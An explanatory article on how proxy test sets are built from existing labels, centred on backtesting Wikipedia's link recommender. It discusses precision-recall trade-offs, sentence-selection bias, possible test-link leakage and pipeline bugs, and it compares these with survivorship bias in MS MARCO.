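# Automatically labelled proxy test sets for deployed models, and when human judgement is needed instead

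## What is an automatically labelled proxy test set, and why build one?

A test set is a collection of examples that developers set aside to measure how well a machine-learning model works. Each example pairs an input with a label, the answer the developers treat as correct. They run the model on the inputs and count how often its output matches the labels. Labels commonly come from people who read and answer each input, which is slow and costs money. To avoid that work, developers can build an automatically labelled proxy test set. A program collects answers that somebody already recorded for another purpose, and the developers use them in place of the human judgement they care about.

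An existing label is a label produced as a by-product of other work. Wikipedia's links are an example. In the article on the philosopher Hypatia, an editor has linked the word "Alexandria" to the article on the city. The editor did this for readers, but the link also records that one person thought the word deserved a link and chose a target for it, so anyone building a program that suggests links can use it as a label. Gerlach, Miller and colleagues (2021), in *A Multilingual Entity Linking System for Wikipedia with a Machine-in-the-Loop Approach*, counted about 171 million links in the English edition of Wikipedia and 1.1 million in the much smaller Bengali edition.

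A score on such a set measures how well a model's output agrees with recorded labels, but the developers want to know whether a competent person would approve that output. The two often go together, but not always. Editors often overlook links, so a model can lose points for suggesting a good link that nobody has added. The score can also be too high. Gerlach and colleagues warn that their model can imitate articles with too many links, and it earns points for doing so if the test sentences come from articles with the same fault. They call their test set a "gold-standard dataset", a name researchers normally keep for labels from careful annotators. Elsewhere they call scoring on it a "proxy-evaluation", which is a better description.

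### Wikipedia's link recommender

The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia, built its link recommender, publicly called "Add a link", mainly for new editors. The software searches an article for words and phrases that editors have used as link text elsewhere in the same language edition, and looks up which articles those links led to. A classifier then gives each pairing of phrase and article a probability, based mostly on simple clues such as how often editors have made that exact link and how closely the phrase resembles the article's title. Pairings with a probability above a chosen threshold become suggestions.

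A newcomer who opens the feature sees suggested links highlighted in the text. Each article typically shows the three suggestions with the highest probabilities, according to *FY2024-25 Q4 Goal*, an engineering log that isarantopoulos (2025) opened on Phabricator, Wikimedia's public task tracker. The newcomer answers yes, no or skip to each, and the software saves the accepted links together as one edit. A more experienced editor can revert (undo) this edit like any other.

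The feature seems to do what the foundation hoped. Staff writing on Wikimedia Phabricator cite a 2021 analysis in which it raised newcomers' chance of making a first article edit by 16.6% over the baseline, and their chance of staying on as editors by 16.2%. It also creates work for patrollers, the volunteers who check other people's recent edits. According to a separate Phabricator ticket, most Wikipedias have decided that the benefit is worth the extra work, though some of the larger communities wanted to discuss it first.

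One complaint, which staff copied into Wikimedia Phabricator's *When a Link Suggestion is reverted, the same suggestion should not be suggested again*, illustrates that burden. An English Wikipedia editor had reverted the same link three times. It led from the article on Cecil Duncan to the Eastern Canada Amateur Hockey Association, which existed only from 1906 to 1909, but the article referred to a similarly named association from the 1940s. Newcomers kept accepting the suggested link in good faith. A newcomer's acceptance is evidence that a suggestion is good, but it is weaker evidence than the judgement of someone who knows the subject and the rules.

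Each edition has a style guide on linking. An article should generally link a given concept only once, for instance, and in some languages editors do not link dates or years. A suggested link can lead to the right article and still be unwelcome. English Wikipedia editors reverted newcomers' links on "Central America" and "South America" because the style guide discourages links to such familiar places. Gerlach and colleagues found that when they gave the model a phrase that editors had linked, it chose the right target more than 94% of the time in all six languages they tested. Deciding whether to link a phrase at all was much harder. That decision depends on house style, so someone who knows the edition has to make it.

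### Precision, recall, F1 and the threshold

Suppose a model makes 10 suggestions on a small test set whose sentences contain 16 labelled links, and 8 of the 10 are correct, in the sense that they match a label. Precision is the share of the suggestions that are correct, here 8/10 = 0.80. Recall is the share of the labelled links that the model found, 8/16 = 0.50. F1 combines the two into one number, their harmonic mean:

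F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.80 × 0.50 / 1.30 ≈ 0.62

People use the harmonic mean because it stays close to the smaller of the two values. A model that made a single suggestion and got it right would have a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 1/16, about 0.06. The ordinary average of those is 0.53, a middling score for a nearly useless model, while the F1 is 0.12.

The Wikipedia recommender's suggestions must match a label exactly. A label consists of the article containing the link, the article it leads to and the link text, so a suggestion with the right target but a slightly longer phrase counts as an error. Gerlach and colleagues use the "micro" version of these measures, which adds up the counts over all test sentences before dividing, so sentences with many links get more weight than sentences with one.

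Raising the threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall, because the model then suggests only links to which it assigns a high probability. Their results for English Wikipedia show how large this trade-off can be. The last column gives their estimate, based on a random sample of 1,000 articles, of how many articles in the whole edition would get at least five suggestions.

| Threshold | Precision | Recall | F1 | Articles with five or more suggestions |
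|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 3,121,269 |
| 0.3 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 1,747,910 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 898,925 |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 230,973 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 6,242 |

F1 is highest at a threshold of 0.3, where one suggestion in four disagrees with the labels. The default threshold is 0.5, according to a ticket on Wikimedia Phabricator. F1 weights precision and recall equally, but the developers care more about precision because a bad suggestion can discourage a volunteer. Missing a link does little harm, since there are already more links to add than people to add them. If recall falls too far, however, the feature runs out of links to suggest. In Bengali, the estimated number of articles with five suggestions falls to zero at a threshold of 0.8.

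### Why the developers wanted an automatic test

Gerlach and colleagues recruited one volunteer who knew the local community for each of six languages. Each volunteer judged the model's suggestions in 60 randomly chosen articles, for a total of 956 links. But Wikipedia has more than 300 language editions, and the recommender needs a separate model for each. Staff on Wikimedia Phabricator speak of training and running "300 or more different models". Reviewing all of them at the same rate would take nearly 50,000 judgements and about 300 volunteers, each fluent in the right language.

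Many editions have almost no such volunteers. In 2025, an engineer planning a release to new languages checked how active the three smallest candidates were and reported the figures in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add a Link* ticket. Over 30 days, the Greenlandic edition had five edits to articles, the Tigrinya edition six, and the edition in Paiwan, an indigenous language of Taiwan, three. Gerlach and colleagues had expected automatic evaluation to become more important as the recommender spread to smaller Wikipedias, where expert review would not always be feasible. But the editions that depend most on the automatic score also have the fewest people to notice when it is misleading.

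Even a complete round of human review would soon go out of date. A ticket on Wikimedia Phabricator from about early 2025 lists models for several large editions, including Spanish and French, that were all more than two and a half years old, and most nearly four. Models that old never suggest links to articles created after their training, and editors' habits may have changed since then. Staff trained the model for each language by hand. In *Make airflow-dag for addalink training pipeline output compatible with deployed model*, on Wikimedia Phabricator, they proposed an automated process that could retrain the models "every month or so". At that pace, 300 languages would produce 3,600 new models a year, more than volunteers could review.

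Engineers also need scores during development, long before they have anything to show a reviewer. The 2025 log that isarantopoulos opened has several examples. In one, the engineers considered replacing hundreds of models with a single model for all languages because maintaining so many was tedious. They compared the two options with a few lines of code, using earlier test results, and found that 289 languages met the release standard with separate models and 225 with the single one.

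The same log records a fault that human reviewers would probably have missed. New training software, tested on the Tatar edition, gave a precision of 0.99 but a recall of only 0.11, where older code had reached a recall of 0.36. The engineer compared the two training sets and found that the new code was dropping links that pass through redirects, the pages that forward an alternative title to the real article. After the fix, recall was 0.55, high enough above the old figure that the engineer wanted to check it further. Reviewers would have found almost nothing wrong with the faulty model's suggestions. A reviewer who sees only a model's output cannot count the links it failed to make, which is why the volunteers in the 2021 study could measure precision but not recall. Labels that exist independently of the model make it possible to measure recall, though only against the links that editors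 happened to record.

### Other sources of labels, and two uses for the score

Ready-made labels can come from sources other than links. In relation extraction, software reads text to pull out facts such as who founded which company. A program can label sentences for this task by matching them to facts already in a database, a method called distant supervision. Coding benchmarks often take the tests that programmers merged with a change to their software and run them on a model's attempt at the same change. Developers can also have a large language model write the labels. These are ready-made only in a loose sense, because nobody recorded them in the course of other work, but they also save people from having to judge the examples.

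Developers can use the score from a proxy test set in two ways. They can treat it as a substitute for human judgement and deploy a model that scores well without anyone examining its output first. Or they can use it as a filter, rejecting models that score badly and having people judge the rest. Filtering is more forgiving when a bad model scores well, because reviewers or users still have to assess it. But if a good model scores badly because the labels are poor, the mistake is harder to catch, since nobody has a reason to look at that model again.

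Wikimedia uses its test set to decide which models to release, requiring a precision of about 0.75 and a recall of at least 0.20. The ticket on Wikimedia Phabricator reports that 278 of the 301 languages attempted in the first large round of training passed. The other 23 got no model, either because their scores were too low or because the training did not finish. *Q1 FY2025-26 Goal* (isarantopoulos, 2025) reports that when engineers retrained everything in 2025, 296 editions passed and 18 failed, with English still to come. However, one engineer noticed that some of the older models then in use had fallen slightly short of the standard.

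In *Q2 FY2025-26 Goal*, OKarakaya-WMF (2025) planned to follow the filter with a check on users, releasing the new models in batches and monitoring the acceptance rate, the share of displayed suggestions that users accept. This second check reaches fewer editions than the first. Wikimedia published 297 retrained models, but as of a count in late November 2025, users had accepted or rejected suggestions in only 114 editions since June. Some of the others did not yet offer the feature to newcomers. The first editions in which the engineers replaced an existing model to compare acceptance before and after included Italian, Lithuanian and Volapük. The engineers got results for Italian, but nobody was using the feature in the other two, so the automatic score was the only evaluation of their new models.

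## How is such a test set built from labels that already exist?

Developers test a link recommender automatically by hiding links that editors have already made and counting how many the model restores. Staff at the Wikimedia Foundation call this backtesting. A ticket on Wikimedia Phabricator listed the steps: get a test set, write code that computes precision and recall, run it on four languages besides English, and look through the false positives (suggestions that match no label) for ways to improve the algorithm.

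### The recipe

Gerlach and colleagues built a separate set for each of their six languages. The steps were:

1. Take a dump, which is a complete copy of one language edition that Wikimedia publishes for download, and parse the markup to find the links.
2. From each article, take the first sentence that contains at least one link. Later sentences are more likely to lack links, because editors should link a concept only once.
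3. Collect up to 200,000 sentences.
4. Put half of them in a training set and half in a test set.
5. In each test sentence, replace every link with its plain text and keep the removed links as labels.
6. Run the recommender on the plain text.
7. Count a suggestion as correct only if the article it appears in, the link text and the target all match a label.
8. Compute precision and recall at ten thresholds, from 0.0 to 0.9.

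The test sets for five of the six languages each have 100,000 sentences and between 208,000 and 302,000 links. Bengali Wikipedia had only about 92,000 articles at the time, so its test set has 43,000 sentences and 78,000 links. Developers who follow the instructions in Wikimedia's *MediaWiki AddLink Extension Model and API*, the documentation published with the code, score only the first 10,000 sentences. In most of these languages, those sentences contain more than 20,000 links, enough to keep the random error in a recall figure below one percentage point, but choices and mistakes in building the set can cause much larger errors.

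In step 6, the recommender looks up phrases of one to ten words in its anchor dictionary, the table that pairs editors' link texts with the articles they link to. It tries longer phrases first and ignores any phrase that editors link less than 6.5% of the times it appears. If a phrase has several possible targets, the recommender can suggest only the most probable one.

Suggestions cannot overlap, so a long phrase can block a shorter one. This probably explains why recall in the Vietnamese results rose from 0.705 to 0.768 when the threshold went from 0.0 to 0.1, even though raising the threshold should only remove suggestions. At 0.0 the software accepts the longest phrase it recognises, however improbable the link, and skips any shorter phrase inside it, even one that the editor actually linked.

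### Scoring one sentence by hand

Gerlach and colleagues use the Wikipedia article on Hypatia as an example. Its opening sentence calls her a "Neoplatonist philosopher, astronomer, and mathematician" of Alexandria, Egypt, then part of the Eastern Roman Empire. Suppose that editors have linked five phrases in this sentence, and that a model, given the plain text, produces the suggestions below. The labels and the model's output are invented for illustration. The threshold is 0.5.

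| Phrase the editors linked | Editors' target | Model's suggestion | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexandria | Alexandria | "Alexandria" → Alexandria | 0.91 | Correct |
| mathematician | Mathematician | "mathematician" → Mathematician | 0.77 | Correct |
| Neoplatonist | Neoplatonism | "Neoplatonist philosopher" → Neoplatonism | 0.71 | Wrong phrase |
| (no link) | (none) | "Egypt" → Egypt | 0.56 | No such label |
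| Eastern Roman Empire | Byzantine Empire | "Eastern Roman Empire" → Roman Empire | 0.52 | Wrong target |
| astronomer | Astronomer | "astronomer" → Astronomer | 0.41 | Below the threshold |

The model makes five suggestions and two are correct, so precision is 2/5 = 0.40. It finds two of the five labels, so recall is also 0.40. Raising the threshold to 0.6 removes two wrong suggestions, which increases precision to 2/3 = 0.67 and leaves recall unchanged. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 adds one correct suggestion, "astronomer", so precision is 3/6 = 0.50 and recall is 3/5 = 0.60.

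The "Neoplatonist" row lowers precision because the suggestion matches no label, and it lowers recall because the editors' label stays unmatched. Yet a reader who clicked the suggested link would arrive at the right article. If the developers compared only the targets, the same output would score 0.60 on both measures at the original threshold.

Exact matching is defensible here because the software inserts its links at particular words, and editors care which words those are. Gerlach and colleagues note that editors of the Hypatia article had to choose between linking "female mathematician" and "Alexandrine female mathematician". But tests of entity linking, the general task of connecting phrases to entries in a database or encyclopedia, have no common matching rule. Some allow overlapping labels, so both "female" and "female mathematician" can count. Comparing scores from tests with different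 rules is therefore a poor way to judge which model is better.

### The 2021 scores

The table shows the results at two thresholds. Wikimedia launched the feature with a threshold of 0.5. In 2025 a staff member wrote on Wikimedia Phabricator that the default had since gone up to 0.6, though each community can change it.

| Language | Precision at 0.5 | Recall at 0.5 | F1 at 0.5 | Precision at 0.6 | Recall at 0.6 | F1 at 0.6 |
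|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 0.754 | 0.349 | 0.477 | 0.797 | 0.299 | 0.435 |
| Bengali | 0.743 | 0.297 | 0.425 | 0.801 | 0.221 | 0.346 |
| Czech | 0.778 | 0.430 | 0.554 | 0.826 | 0.359 | 0.500 |
| Vietnamese | 0.903 | 0.656 | 0.760 | 0.932 | 0.605 | 0.733 |
| English | 0.832 | 0.457 | 0.590 | 0.866 | 0.391 | 0.539 |
| French | 0.823 | 0.464 | 0.593 | 0.864 | 0.403 | 0.550 |

Only three of the six languages in Gerlach and colleagues' results have a setting with a precision of at least 80% and a recall above 40%, although they write that every language has one. English, French and Vietnamese meet both conditions at a threshold of 0.5, but Czech, Arabic and Bengali do not meet them at any of the ten thresholds. Czech comes very close, since linear interpolation between two of its results puts recall just under 0.40 at a precision of exactly 0.80. Recall is much lower for Arabic and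 Bengali. Bengali precision first reaches 0.80 at a threshold of 0.6, where recall is only 0.22. Arabic precision is narrowly below 0.80 at that threshold, and at 0.7 it is 0.845, with a recall of 0.23.

The abstract goes further and reports a recall of at least 50% at a precision above 80% for all six languages. In the results, only Vietnamese meets both figures at any reported threshold, although English would just reach them somewhere between 0.4 and 0.5. The claims may be left over from an earlier version. The work log in Wikimedia Phabricator's *In-depth analysis of link-recommendation model* shows that the researchers changed the model's filters in March 2021 and revised the paper in May, after a conference had rejected it. The individual results are a better guide to the smaller languages. For example, the Bengali model misses 70% of the labelled links at a threshold of 0.5.

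### Which sentences and links to include

*Wikimarks* (2022) describes how to use the same approach to build test sets from the work of Wikipedia's authors for other tasks, such as finding relevant paragraphs, ranking entities and predicting an article's outline. In each case somebody has to choose which items to include before any model runs, and that choice affects the score.

The recipe for links excludes articles that have none, because they provide no labels. This can remove most of a small edition. Tibetan Wikipedia had about 12,000 articles, but most of them seem to have had no links, and the code found only 27 sentences for training and 27 for testing. The resulting model made no suggestions on the test sentences, so the program crashed when it calculated precision by dividing zero by zero. According to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Fix ZeroDivisionError when running backtesting evaluation*,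 engineers fixed the crash by changing the code to report the value as undefined. However, a set of 27 sentences would be little use even for a model that did make suggestions; if it made only one, for example, its precision would be either 0.00 or 1.00.

Builders may also want to leave out certain kinds of link. After volunteers complained, the researchers removed links to disambiguation pages, lists and years from the anchor dictionary, which contains every target the model can suggest. In 2025 staff did the same for countries and continents on English Wikipedia, because most of the recommender's breaches of the local rule against excessive linking were links to countries.

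The test labels need the same filter as the dictionary. Suppose the builders remove Nigeria from the dictionary but keep the editors' links to Nigeria in the test set. Each of those links then counts as a miss by the model, so recall falls even though the suggestions now follow the style guide more closely. Filtering both avoids this drop, but the new score then comes from a slightly different test and is hard to compare with the old one.

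### What to count as a wrong answer

Wikipedia's software stores the links that editors add, but nothing records an editor's decision to leave a phrase unlinked. The test set's builders therefore have plenty of positive examples but have to produce the negative ones (links that should not be there) themselves.

Gerlach and colleagues made negative examples for training in two ways. They paired each phrase that an editor had linked with the other articles in its dictionary entry, and they paired phrases that the editor had left unlinked in the same sentence with every article in their entries. An engineer on Wikimedia Phabricator illustrated the method with a sentence about the Wikimedia Foundation employing software engineers. The phrase "software engineers" links to the article on software engineering, so that pair is a positive example. The word "software" has no link of its own there,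 though it does in other articles, so pairing it with the article "Software" gives a negative example.

This produces far more negatives than positives. One English training set had about 235,000 positive examples and 84.8 million negative ones, or 361 negatives for each positive, according to the engineering log that isarantopoulos opened in 2025. In Tatar, a much smaller edition, the ratio was about 7 to 1. An engineer noted that phrases in small editions tend to have fewer possible targets, which makes the model's task easier.

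The test set contains no list of negatives, so any suggestion without a matching label counts as wrong, however sensible it is. Gerlach and colleagues found that editors had linked only about 40% of the phrases that the dictionary recognised in the test sentences. A program that suggested a link for every recognised phrase would therefore be marked wrong more often than right, even if it always chose the best target.

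The rule also affects comparisons with other software. The researchers ran DBpedia Spotlight, a general-purpose entity linker, on the same test sentences. In English, Spotlight had a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.56, while their own model, at a threshold of 0.4, had a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.51. In French, Spotlight's precision was 0.51 and their model's was 0.78. But Spotlight is designed to identify every entity in a text, and the researchers suspected that it often chose the right article for a phrase that Wikipedia's editors would not link. The test counts such links as errors. The gap therefore shows that their model is better suited to Wikipedia, which is what they needed to know, but it is weak evidence that the model is better at identifying entities. The researchers advise readers to treat the comparison with caution.

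### Do the test links leak into the model?

A model can do well on a test because it has had access to the answers, which developers call leakage. Taking one sentence from each article prevents the simplest form of leakage, since no article supplies sentences to both the training and the test set. The Complex Answer Retrieval track of TREC, a series of competitions in information retrieval, splits its articles by page name. According to TREC CAR's *Data Selection Criteria*, a program converts each name into a number with a hash function, and the remainder after dividing that number by two decides which half the page goes into. A page therefore stays in the same half whenever somebody rebuilds the set.

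The anchor dictionary is a bigger worry because Gerlach and colleagues built it by scanning all of Wikipedia, including the sentences in the test set. In its documentation for the code, Wikimedia tells users to create the dictionary first, then compute the embeddings (lists of numbers that represent what each article is about), and only then select the training and test sentences. The embeddings also come from the full Wikipedia dump. The documentation includes no step for removing the test links from the dictionary or the embeddings.

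Judging by the order of the steps, the test links probably leak into the model, though one of the scripts could contain an undocumented correction.

If thousands of articles link "Alexandria" to the city, one more link has almost no effect. But suppose only one article in the whole edition links a village's old name to the article on the village, and that sentence ends up in the test set. The dictionary then contains the pair only because of the test link, and the model could not put the link back without it. When the recommender works on a real article, the links it is supposed to suggest don't exist yet, so they can't help in this way. The embeddings could leak for a similar reason, because the software that computes them learns from links as well as text.

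If this is right, the scores overstate recall, probably most in small editions, where more phrases appear as link text only once or twice. Developers could measure the effect by removing the test links, rebuilding the dictionary and the embeddings, and then retraining and rescoring the model. A quicker check would correct for the dictionary but not the embeddings. When scoring each test link, developers would subtract one from the count for its pair of phrase and target, and drop the pair if the count fell to zero.

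One line in the documentation describes the final evaluation as running on sentences "in the training set". That would be a worse problem if it were accurate, but it is most likely a slip, because the same document lists separate files for training and test sentences.

### Errors in the code that builds the set

The same code produces the training sentences and the test sentences, so a mistake in it can damage the model, the score or both. Such mistakes can be hard to find. In the 2025 log that isarantopoulos opened, engineers compared new training software with an older version. On English Wikipedia, precision at a threshold of 0.5 was similar, at 0.82 with the new software and 0.81 with the old, but recall was 0.13 with the new and 0.44 with the old.

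The old and new software had collected similar numbers of links, and where they had picked the same sentences, the text was mostly identical. Yet the new software had produced only 57,000 positive training examples, about a quarter as many as the old. To find the cause, an engineer ran the new software's next step on the sentences the old software had collected. The total number of training examples rose from 19 million to 74 million, close to the old software's 85 million. This suggested that most of the shortfall came from how the new software prepared its sentences. After a fix, 33 of the 34 languages tested so far met Wikimedia's standard for release.

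The exception was Tatar, where the new software was still dropping links that pass through redirects. For example, one link led to "Novi-Sad", a redirect in the Latin alphabet to an article with a Cyrillic title, "Нови-Сад". The software did not find "Novi-Sad" in its list of real articles, so it discarded the link. The fix that raised recall from 0.11 to 0.55 recovered about 31,000 positive training examples, an increase of 25%.

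The results at other thresholds suggest what the missing links had done. The faulty model found 47% of the labelled links at a threshold of 0.0, but only 12% at 0.1. It could still find many of the right links, but it gave most of them probabilities below 0.1, which is plausible for a model whose training data lacked many good links. The test labels seem to have been largely intact, since the model could still match so many of them at 0.0. In this case, the low score correctly indicated that the model was bad.

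The score after the fix was well above the older software's 0.36, but it is harder to interpret because each version made its own test set and the two still kept different links. The new software also dropped links to any article if Wikidata, Wikimedia's database of facts, did not record what type of thing the article was about. The engineer thought those links were valid and estimated that they accounted for a 5% difference in positive training examples. The higher recall could mean a better model, easier labels, or both. Running both models on the same test sentences would help to separate these explanations.

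Some mistakes do not affect the score at all. In 2021 Vietnamese was one of the best languages in the automatic test, but early feedback on the live suggestions revealed serious errors. According to the log on Wikimedia Phabricator, they were caused by faulty character encoding in the database that the public service used. The automatic test used local files, where the encoding was correct.

Something similar happened in 2025, when an engineer retrained the English model to stop it from suggesting countries. The new model had a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.44 at a threshold of 0.5, almost the same as before, and a colleague saw no reason for concern. Another colleague then tried it on the article "Igwe of Nnewi kingdom", for which the old model was known to suggest a link to Nigeria, and the new model made the same suggestion. The engineer had probably trained it from a version of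 the code that did not include the change. After a second round of training, the suggestion disappeared.

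## Why take only the first qualifying sentence, and what does that distort?

Gerlach and colleagues wanted test sentences in which editors had already added every appropriate link, and expected to find them near the tops of articles. Editors should generally link a concept only once, so a later sentence can mention Alexandria without a link even though the first mention needed one. In 2025, engineers compared old and new training software in the log that isarantopoulos opened, and both versions still took the first qualifying sentence.

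### A concept that editors link only once

Here is a short article, invented for illustration, with brackets around the phrases that editors have linked:

> Maren Holt was a Norwegian [botanist] who studied [mosses] in [Svalbard]. She first visited Svalbard in 1921. Her collection of mosses is now in [Bergen].

Suppose developers remove the links and give each sentence separately to a model that recognises all four concepts wherever they occur.

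| Sentence | Model's suggestions | Suggestions that match a label |
|---|---|---|
| First | botanist, mosses, Svalbard | 3 of 3 |
| Second | Svalbard | 0 of 1 |
| Third | mosses, Bergen | 1 of 2 |

Precision is 1.00 on the first sentence but 4/6 = 0.67 on all three. Both errors are repeat links, which an editor would also reject. The live recommender should not make them, because Gerlach and colleagues include linking only once among the constraints on its output. In a real article, the software can detect that the first sentence already links to Svalbard. A test on isolated sentences removes that information and then counts the repeat as a mistake.

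Even opening sentences can lack good links, because editors overlook some and occasionally save one for later. English Wikipedia's style guide at one time suggested that editors of general-interest articles might keep some links out of the summary until the text had defined the term. If a model suggests such a link in the opening, the suggestion counts as an error and lowers its measured precision. The first-sentence rule makes these unfair errors less common, but it creates other problems, most of which make the score too high.

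### Opening sentences and body text

A Wikipedia article usually opens with a definition full of links. Sentences in the English test set average 2.3 links, roughly a twelfth of the 27 or so in an average English article. A suggestion in such a sentence has a good chance of matching a label, which probably raises precision. Recall is probably also higher, because definitions contain many occupations, places and other common links that the model has seen thousands of times. But link density does not explain the differences between languages. Arabic has the densest test sentences, with 3.0 links each, but one of the lowest precisions.

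The live feature mostly works on different text. It gives priority to articles with few links, according to the log that isarantopoulos opened, and it can suggest links anywhere in them. The reverted links on "Central America" and "South America" were in a sentence that a staff member quoted from the body of an article about a film. The sentence lists eight places where the streaming service Crunchyroll had released the film, including North America, Europe and India, and editors had linked only the Commonwealth of Independent States. The staff member asked whether the model shouldn't learn on its own to leave such words unlinked.

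The training data makes that difficult because its sentences also come from the tops of articles, where editors may well link the name of a country or continent to say where something is. The model's clues describe the phrase, the possible target and the article as a whole, but not the sentence or its position. It therefore gives "South America" the same probability in an article's opening definition as in a list near the end. If editors link a phrase less often in body text, that probability is too high there, and more bad suggestions will pass the threshold than the test indicates.

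But the test could also understate the precision that newcomers see. It counts every suggestion above the threshold, while newcomers typically see only the top three in an article, which should be more accurate than the rest. Developers can't tell from the test which of these opposing effects is larger.

### Sentences where the right answer is no link

Many sentences need no links, and a good recommender suggests none for them. The selection rule excludes all of these sentences from the test. Excluding them doesn't affect recall, because they contain no labels. But any suggestion in them would count as wrong, so excluding them can only raise precision or leave it unchanged.

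Suppose a model makes 200 suggestions in first sentences and 160 are correct, giving a precision of 160/200 = 0.80. If the developers then run it on sentences that need no link and it makes 60 more suggestions, all wrong, overall precision falls to 160/260 = 0.62. Even 14 wrong suggestions would bring it below 0.75, Wikimedia's standard for release.

Developers cannot fix this by adding every unlinked sentence to the test set, because the software cannot determine why a sentence has no links. The second sentence about Maren Holt has none because an earlier sentence already links to Svalbard. Another may have none because no editor has added one yet, and a model that suggests a good link there would unfairly lose precision. Someone has to read the sentences to tell the two cases apart.

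### Stubs, unlinked articles and bots

Each article supplies one sentence, so an article of two sentences counts about as much as one of 300. The effect on the score is hard to predict, though very short articles are probably easier because they often have conventional openings. But the live feature shows only a few suggestions per article, regardless of length, so giving long articles no extra weight matches how people use the feature fairly well.

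The test set also excludes articles with no links, which is more worrying because the feature gives priority to articles with few links. An article without links is likely to be new or to have an obscure subject, and the anchor dictionary may lack many of its phrases. Recall would then be lower on these articles than on the test set, while precision could be higher or lower. Developers can't measure either by hiding existing links, because these articles have none.

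Articles written by bots (programs that edit automatically) may have had the largest effect. Gerlach and colleagues report that bots created more than 60% of the articles in Vietnamese Wikipedia, compared with less than 10% in most other languages. Many Vietnamese articles consist of a few heavily linked sentences, and the researchers suspect that this is why the language had by far the best scores. A bot can produce thousands of articles by putting different names into the same sentence. Dividing the sentences by article does not help much, because near-copies still end up in both the training and test sets.

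Other figures from the same evaluation fit this explanation. At a threshold of 0.9, the Vietnamese model still found 43% of the labelled links, with a precision of 0.995, while none of the other five models found more than 15%. Many formulaic sentences with almost certain links would produce this pattern. The Vietnamese model also had few links left to suggest. At a threshold of 0.5, only about 2% of the edition's articles would get five or more suggestions, compared with about 18% in Czech. The volunteer who reviewed the Vietnamese suggestions was also less impressed than the test score would imply.

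Still, the researchers present the explanation as speculation. Removing the bot-written articles and scoring the model again would test it. The same check would be useful for Tatar, where the retrained 2025 model's recall was 0.55 at a threshold of 0.1 and 0.54 at 0.9. Formulaic articles could explain why recall hardly changed, but so could a fault in the new software.

### Other ways to choose the test items

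The obvious alternatives solve some of these problems and introduce new ones.

| Selection rule | What it repairs | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Every sentence | Includes body text and sentences without links | Counts repeat mentions and neglected links as errors; long articles dominate |
| A random sample of sentences | The same, with less computation | The same, with more random error |
| Only articles that editors rate as high quality | Fewer neglected links | Long, well-linked articles are unlike those the feature serves; small editions have few of them |
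| Links that editors added after a cut-off date | Keeps test links out of the training data; includes thinly linked articles | Few links in most languages; no verdict on the model's other suggestions |

Repeat mentions are the easiest problem to fix. Developers could ignore any suggestion whose target the article already links in an earlier sentence, counting it as neither right nor wrong. Or they could run the model on whole articles and make it follow the link-once rule, which would give the model in the Maren Holt example four out of four. Neither method deals with links that editors have neglected, which are probably more common further down the page. A whole-article score is therefore likely to be too low, whereas a first-sentence score is likely to be too high. Calculating both would show developers how much the score depends on this choice.

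Using high-quality articles should reduce the number of neglected links, since several experienced editors have usually read them. But a model that does well on a long, polished biography may do badly on a short article about a village. A small edition may also have too few polished articles for a test.

Links added after a cut-off date come closest to the real task. In *Entity Insertion in Multilingual Linked Corpora*, Feith, Arora and colleagues (2024) used such links to build a test set for a related problem. Their model receives an article and the title of another article, and must choose the best place in the text for a link to it. They compared copies of Wikipedia in 105 languages from 1 October and 1 November 2023, and used the links that appeared only in the later copy as test items. The training links came from earlier copies, so the two sets could not overlap. For each new link,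 they searched the article's history for the edit that added it and compared the text before and after.

Developers of a link recommender could give their model the earlier text and check whether it suggests the link that an editor later added. This test would cover body text, and even articles that had no links before the edit. If the developers also built the anchor dictionary from the earlier copy, the test links could not leak into it.

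Much of the data would be useless for this purpose, however, because Wikipedia's recommender can only link words that are already in the article. Feith and colleagues found that 60–70% of new links had no suitable place in the earlier text. The editor had written new words along with the link, sometimes a whole section, so the recommender's developers would have to discard those cases. Most languages also had few new links. The researchers did not have enough to train their model, so they trained it first on existing links, after deleting words or sentences around some of them to imitate articles that did not yet mention the target. An edition with a handful of edits a month, like Greenlandic or Tigrinya, would provide almost no test links.

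Precision would also be hard to measure. An editor who adds one link may not have considered every other phrase in the article, so the edit doesn't show whether the model's other suggestions are good. Feith and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the model the article to link to and having it rank only the possible places for the link, whereas a recommender also has to decide what to link.

Once a model is in use, some of the new links will be its own suggestions that newcomers accepted. A test that included them would favour any new model that resembled the old one. Wikimedia records which links newcomers accept through the feature, so its engineers could exclude them.

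### A search dataset with one marked answer

Researchers have measured the effects of selection and incomplete labels more thoroughly for MS MARCO, a popular dataset for training and testing search systems. Its builders took questions that people had typed into Bing. For each question, an assessor saw about ten passages, wrote an answer and marked the passage that contained it. Some assessors marked more than one, but nobody asked them to find every good passage or the best one. If none of the passages contained an answer, the builders left the question out of the test for ranking systems.

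Gupta and MacAvaney (2022) found in *On Survivorship Bias in MS MARCO* that this rule removed 38% of the training questions and 45% of the development questions. They read 150 of the discarded questions and found only four badly formed. When they ran four ranking systems on 50 of the sensible ones, the best system found an answer in its top ten passages for 34 of them, so most of these questions had answers in the collection that the assessors never saw. The rule also removed 47% of questions asking for a number but only 28% of those asking for a location.

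To see how this affected the scores, Gupta and MacAvaney simulated stricter versions of the rule, in which assessors would have seen fewer passages and more questions would have dropped out. They scored systems by mean reciprocal rank, which is an average over all questions. A system gets 1 for a question if it ranks the marked passage first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on, and 0 if the passage is outside the top ten. The best system scored 0.332 under the strictest version and 0.365 on the full set. Dropping more questions lowered the scores, which surprised the researchers. If the trend continues when assessors see more than ten passages, the published scores are too low.

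This is a good reason not to guess the direction of a selection effect. We can work out the direction for sentences that need no link, since they can add wrong suggestions but never correct ones. The same reasoning doesn't apply to unlinked Wikipedia articles. The selection rule can also affect the model itself. A ranking system that Gupta and MacAvaney trained on a more heavily filtered set did up to 9.9% worse on versions of the dataset with more complete labels. Wikipedia's recommender also learns from filtered sentences, so better test sentences alone would not remove all the effects of the rule.

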